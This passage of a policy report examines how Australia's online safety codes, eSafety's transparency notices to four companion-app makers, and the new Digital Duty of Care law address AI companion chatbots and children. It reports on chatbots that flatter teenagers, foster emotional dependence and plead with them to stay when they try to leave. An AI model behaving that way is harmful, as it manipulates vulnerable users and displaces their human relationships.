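| Social media, app stores, hosting, internet providers and equipment makers | Registered in June 2023 | December 2023 |
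| Search engines | Postponed in June 2023; revised code registered that September | March 2024 |
| Messaging, email and similar services | Rejected; Commissioner issued a standard in June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Other websites and apps, including file storage | Rejected; Commissioner issued a standard in June 2024 | December 2024 |

Inman Grant rejected two drafts mainly because they did not commit services such as email and file storage to detecting known child sexual abuse material. She carried out her threat to write the rules herself, so the associations lost control of the text. The process was slow, which gave the companies the associations represented an extra year without binding rules.

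The two standards now also apply to AI companions, which few people had in mind in 2023. They require the makers of these products to report child sexual abuse material, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

Inman Grant used the same power more quickly on the search engine code. The draft did not properly address the generative AI that Microsoft and Google had begun adding to their search engines, so she sent it back. About three months later she registered a version that required search companies to reduce the risk of their AI features returning or generating the banned material. California, by comparison, took almost a year to strengthen its first companion-chatbot law.

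### How companion chatbots entered the second round

The second round covers material that adults may lawfully see but children should not, such as pornography, extreme violence and content that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. The associations submitted drafts in February and March 2025. In April, according to eSafety, Inman Grant told them that the drafts did too little about chatbots that simulate sexual interactions with children. She also objected that the drafts relied on parents to turn on protections that should be on by default and did not require important services to check ages.

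The associations submitted new drafts in May. On June 27, Inman Grant registered three of the nine codes, including the one for search engines. She asked for changes to the other six, and eSafety lists companion chatbot features among her main concerns. Everingham's *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes* reports that she publicly threatened to set mandatory standards if the changes fell short. She registered the remaining six in September, and eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* says they apply to companion chatbots.

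The industry associations needed at least three attempts at the codes, and they strengthened the text after the regulator had refused weaker versions. This is good evidence that the threat of a standard improved the codes, although the drafters said in a statement carried by Medianet (2025) that the codes showed "what can be achieved when industry and government work together". The threat was not the only pressure, as the Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025, while the associations were still revising the last six codes.

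### What the codes require, and what they leave out

Most of the second-round rules took effect on March 9, 2026. A companion chatbot's maker must either prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit and other age-inappropriate material or use appropriate age assurance to keep children away from it. The maker must also provide crisis and mental health information. App stores had until September 9 to assess their risks and work out their duties, which include checking ages for apps rated 18+.

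When a 15-year-old in Sydney uses a companion app, the codes bar it from engaging her in explicit sexual roleplay. If the app offers such roleplay to adults, it must check her age by a more reliable method than asking for her birth date. If she mentions suicide, it must offer her help. But the codes don't stop it from telling her every night that it misses her, siding with her in every quarrel with her friends or pleading with her to stay when she says goodbye, because none of this is pornography, violence or encouragement to self-harm.

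When Inman Grant presented the companies' replies to her questions, she described companion chatbots as "entrapping and entrancing impressionable young minds" with sycophantic conversation. The codes probably omit dependence and flattery partly because they grew out of a system for classifying films, publications and games by what they depict, and not only because companies drafted them. That system has no category for a relationship that slowly displaces a teenager's friends, which can happen even if every message is suitable for a child.

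The omission affects many more children than use companion apps. In 2026, eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 and found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. Of the children who had used either, 54% had done so for what eSafety calls companion-type purposes, a broad category that includes asking what to do in a situation. Fewer of them had talked about feelings or difficulties in their lives (22%) or sought advice about their mental health (20%).

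### Four companion companies answer the regulator

On October 16, 2025, five months before the codes took effect, Inman Grant sent legal notices to the makers of Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. She used a different part of the Act, which lets her ask how a company is meeting the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations. The expectations aren't binding, but companies must answer her questions. Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety* gives the maximum penalty as A$825,000 a day.

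The answers covered July to September 2025. All four companies relied on app store ratings or on users' own statements of their age.

| Service | Children aged 10–17 who had ever used it | Trust and safety staff | Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Later change in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 5% | 37 | Yes | Introduced age assurance and removed chat for under-18s |
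| Chai | 1% | 6.5 | No | Ended free access |
| Chub AI | 0.4% | None | No | Withdrew |
| Nomi | 0.3% | None dedicated, out of 7 employees | No | Promised more age assurance |

Within a few months, the notices made public information that might otherwise have emerged only through a leak or a lawsuit. But the companies described their safeguards without showing how well they worked. eSafety asked for the error rate of each tool that detected harmful material, and none of the four companies could supply a full set of figures. Chub AI had no figures, Nomi had stopped recording some of them, and Chai offered only "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI said its methods didn't translate into an error rate.

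eSafety presents the later changes as positive results of the process. Its influence is clearer in some cases than in others:

- **Chai** ended free access on March 8, 2026, the day before the codes took effect, so the codes probably prompted the decision. A subscription will put off many teenagers, but it does not establish anyone's age.
- **Character.AI** had announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors in October 2025, when it was also facing American lawsuits. Australia's part in that decision is uncertain.
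- **Chub AI** blocked Australian users on October 1, 2025, according to eSafety's findings, which was 15 days before the formal notice. Earlier contact with eSafety or the existing standards may explain the withdrawal, but the notice itself can't.

A company's withdrawal from Australia protects only the children who can't get around it. Before Chub AI left, it responded to some Australian searches with a message that the law restricted the content, followed by "Please use a VPN" (software that can disguise a user's location). A company that leaves also has less reason to make its product safer for anyone else.

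eSafety's announcement of the findings mentions no penalty against any of the four. Small companies may give in to a regulator's questions more readily than OpenAI or Google would, so these cases say little about whether the codes could change the conduct of a dominant company that chose to resist.

### Who should write the codes

Critics object to companies writing their own rules. The associations must consult the public, but by then they have chosen the draft's structure and most of its wording. A children's charity or a group of chatbot users can ask for changes, while the associations negotiate directly with the regulator over several rounds. Parliament can't reject the resulting codes. Many participants in a Senate inquiry doubted that the codes would keep children safe, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*.

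A review of the Act recommended instead that the Commissioner write mandatory codes, with scrutiny by Parliament, according to *Response to the Online Safety Act Review* (2026) by Digital Rights Watch, a group that campaigns for privacy and free expression online.

eSafety replies that the Act requires industry to draft the codes, so the Commissioner had no power to start with a text of her own. She could only refuse a weak one, which she did in both rounds. This answers the charge that she let companies write whatever they liked. It doesn't answer the complaint about users, who would have had more influence if the associations had needed their agreement before submitting a draft.

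The other main criticism concerns adults' privacy, and has been loudest over Australia's ban on social media for children under 16. Biometric Update's *Age checks for social media not ready, says Australian parliamentary committee* describes widespread distrust of how companies would handle age-check data, and reports that the committee wanted to delay the ban until June 2026. The ban still began in December 2025. The privacy concern is stronger for companion chatbots because they also store users' private conversations.

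Inman Grant argues in eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* that the codes only bring to the internet the "commonsense protections we all grew up with". The comparison is imperfect, because an adult who shows ID at a bar usually leaves no record, while an online age check may create one. A better defence of the codes is that a chatbot's maker can avoid age checks by keeping the restricted material out of its product. Adults who want a chatbot for sexual roleplay will still have to accept the checks.

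### The law that will replace the codes

On November 25, 2026, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care legislation, which replaces the codes with a general duty on online services to prevent foreseeable harm. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies will have to assess their risks in writing every year and give under-18s stronger protection against pornography and material on suicide and eating disorders. Penalties will rise to 5% of global revenue, according to *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026). The law also aims to let people sue over harm from a platform's design, though the legal academics So quotes discuss this right mainly for social media.

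The September draft of the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would have repealed the codes and standards 12 months after becoming law. If the final Act keeps that timetable, the companion chatbot rules will last less than two years. COPPA's actual-knowledge test, by contrast, has been in place since 1998. Australia's codes were too narrow, but they did not prevent Parliament from going further.

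The new law may also cover emotional dependence. In October, the lower house amended the bill to cover chatbot conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy" and encourages a child's dependence "in place of human relationships" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House*, 2026). Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment does not stop children from using chatbots.

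If the Senate passed that wording, it would partly fill the largest gap in the codes. It would not cover a chatbot that flatters a teenager without simulating intimacy, or one that fosters dependence in an adult. The regulator might also struggle to show that a chatbot encouraged a child to depend on it instead of on people, since lonely children may turn to chatbots because they already have few friends.

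To enforce such a rule, the regulator would need to know how chatbots behave in long conversations. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that Inman Grant said in November that companies' policies and assurances can't establish whether safeguards work. The September draft would have let her office and approved university researchers open accounts under false identities to test how a service responds. With that power, her office could pose as a lonely 15-year-old girl for several weeks and see how a chatbot responds when the user tries to leave.
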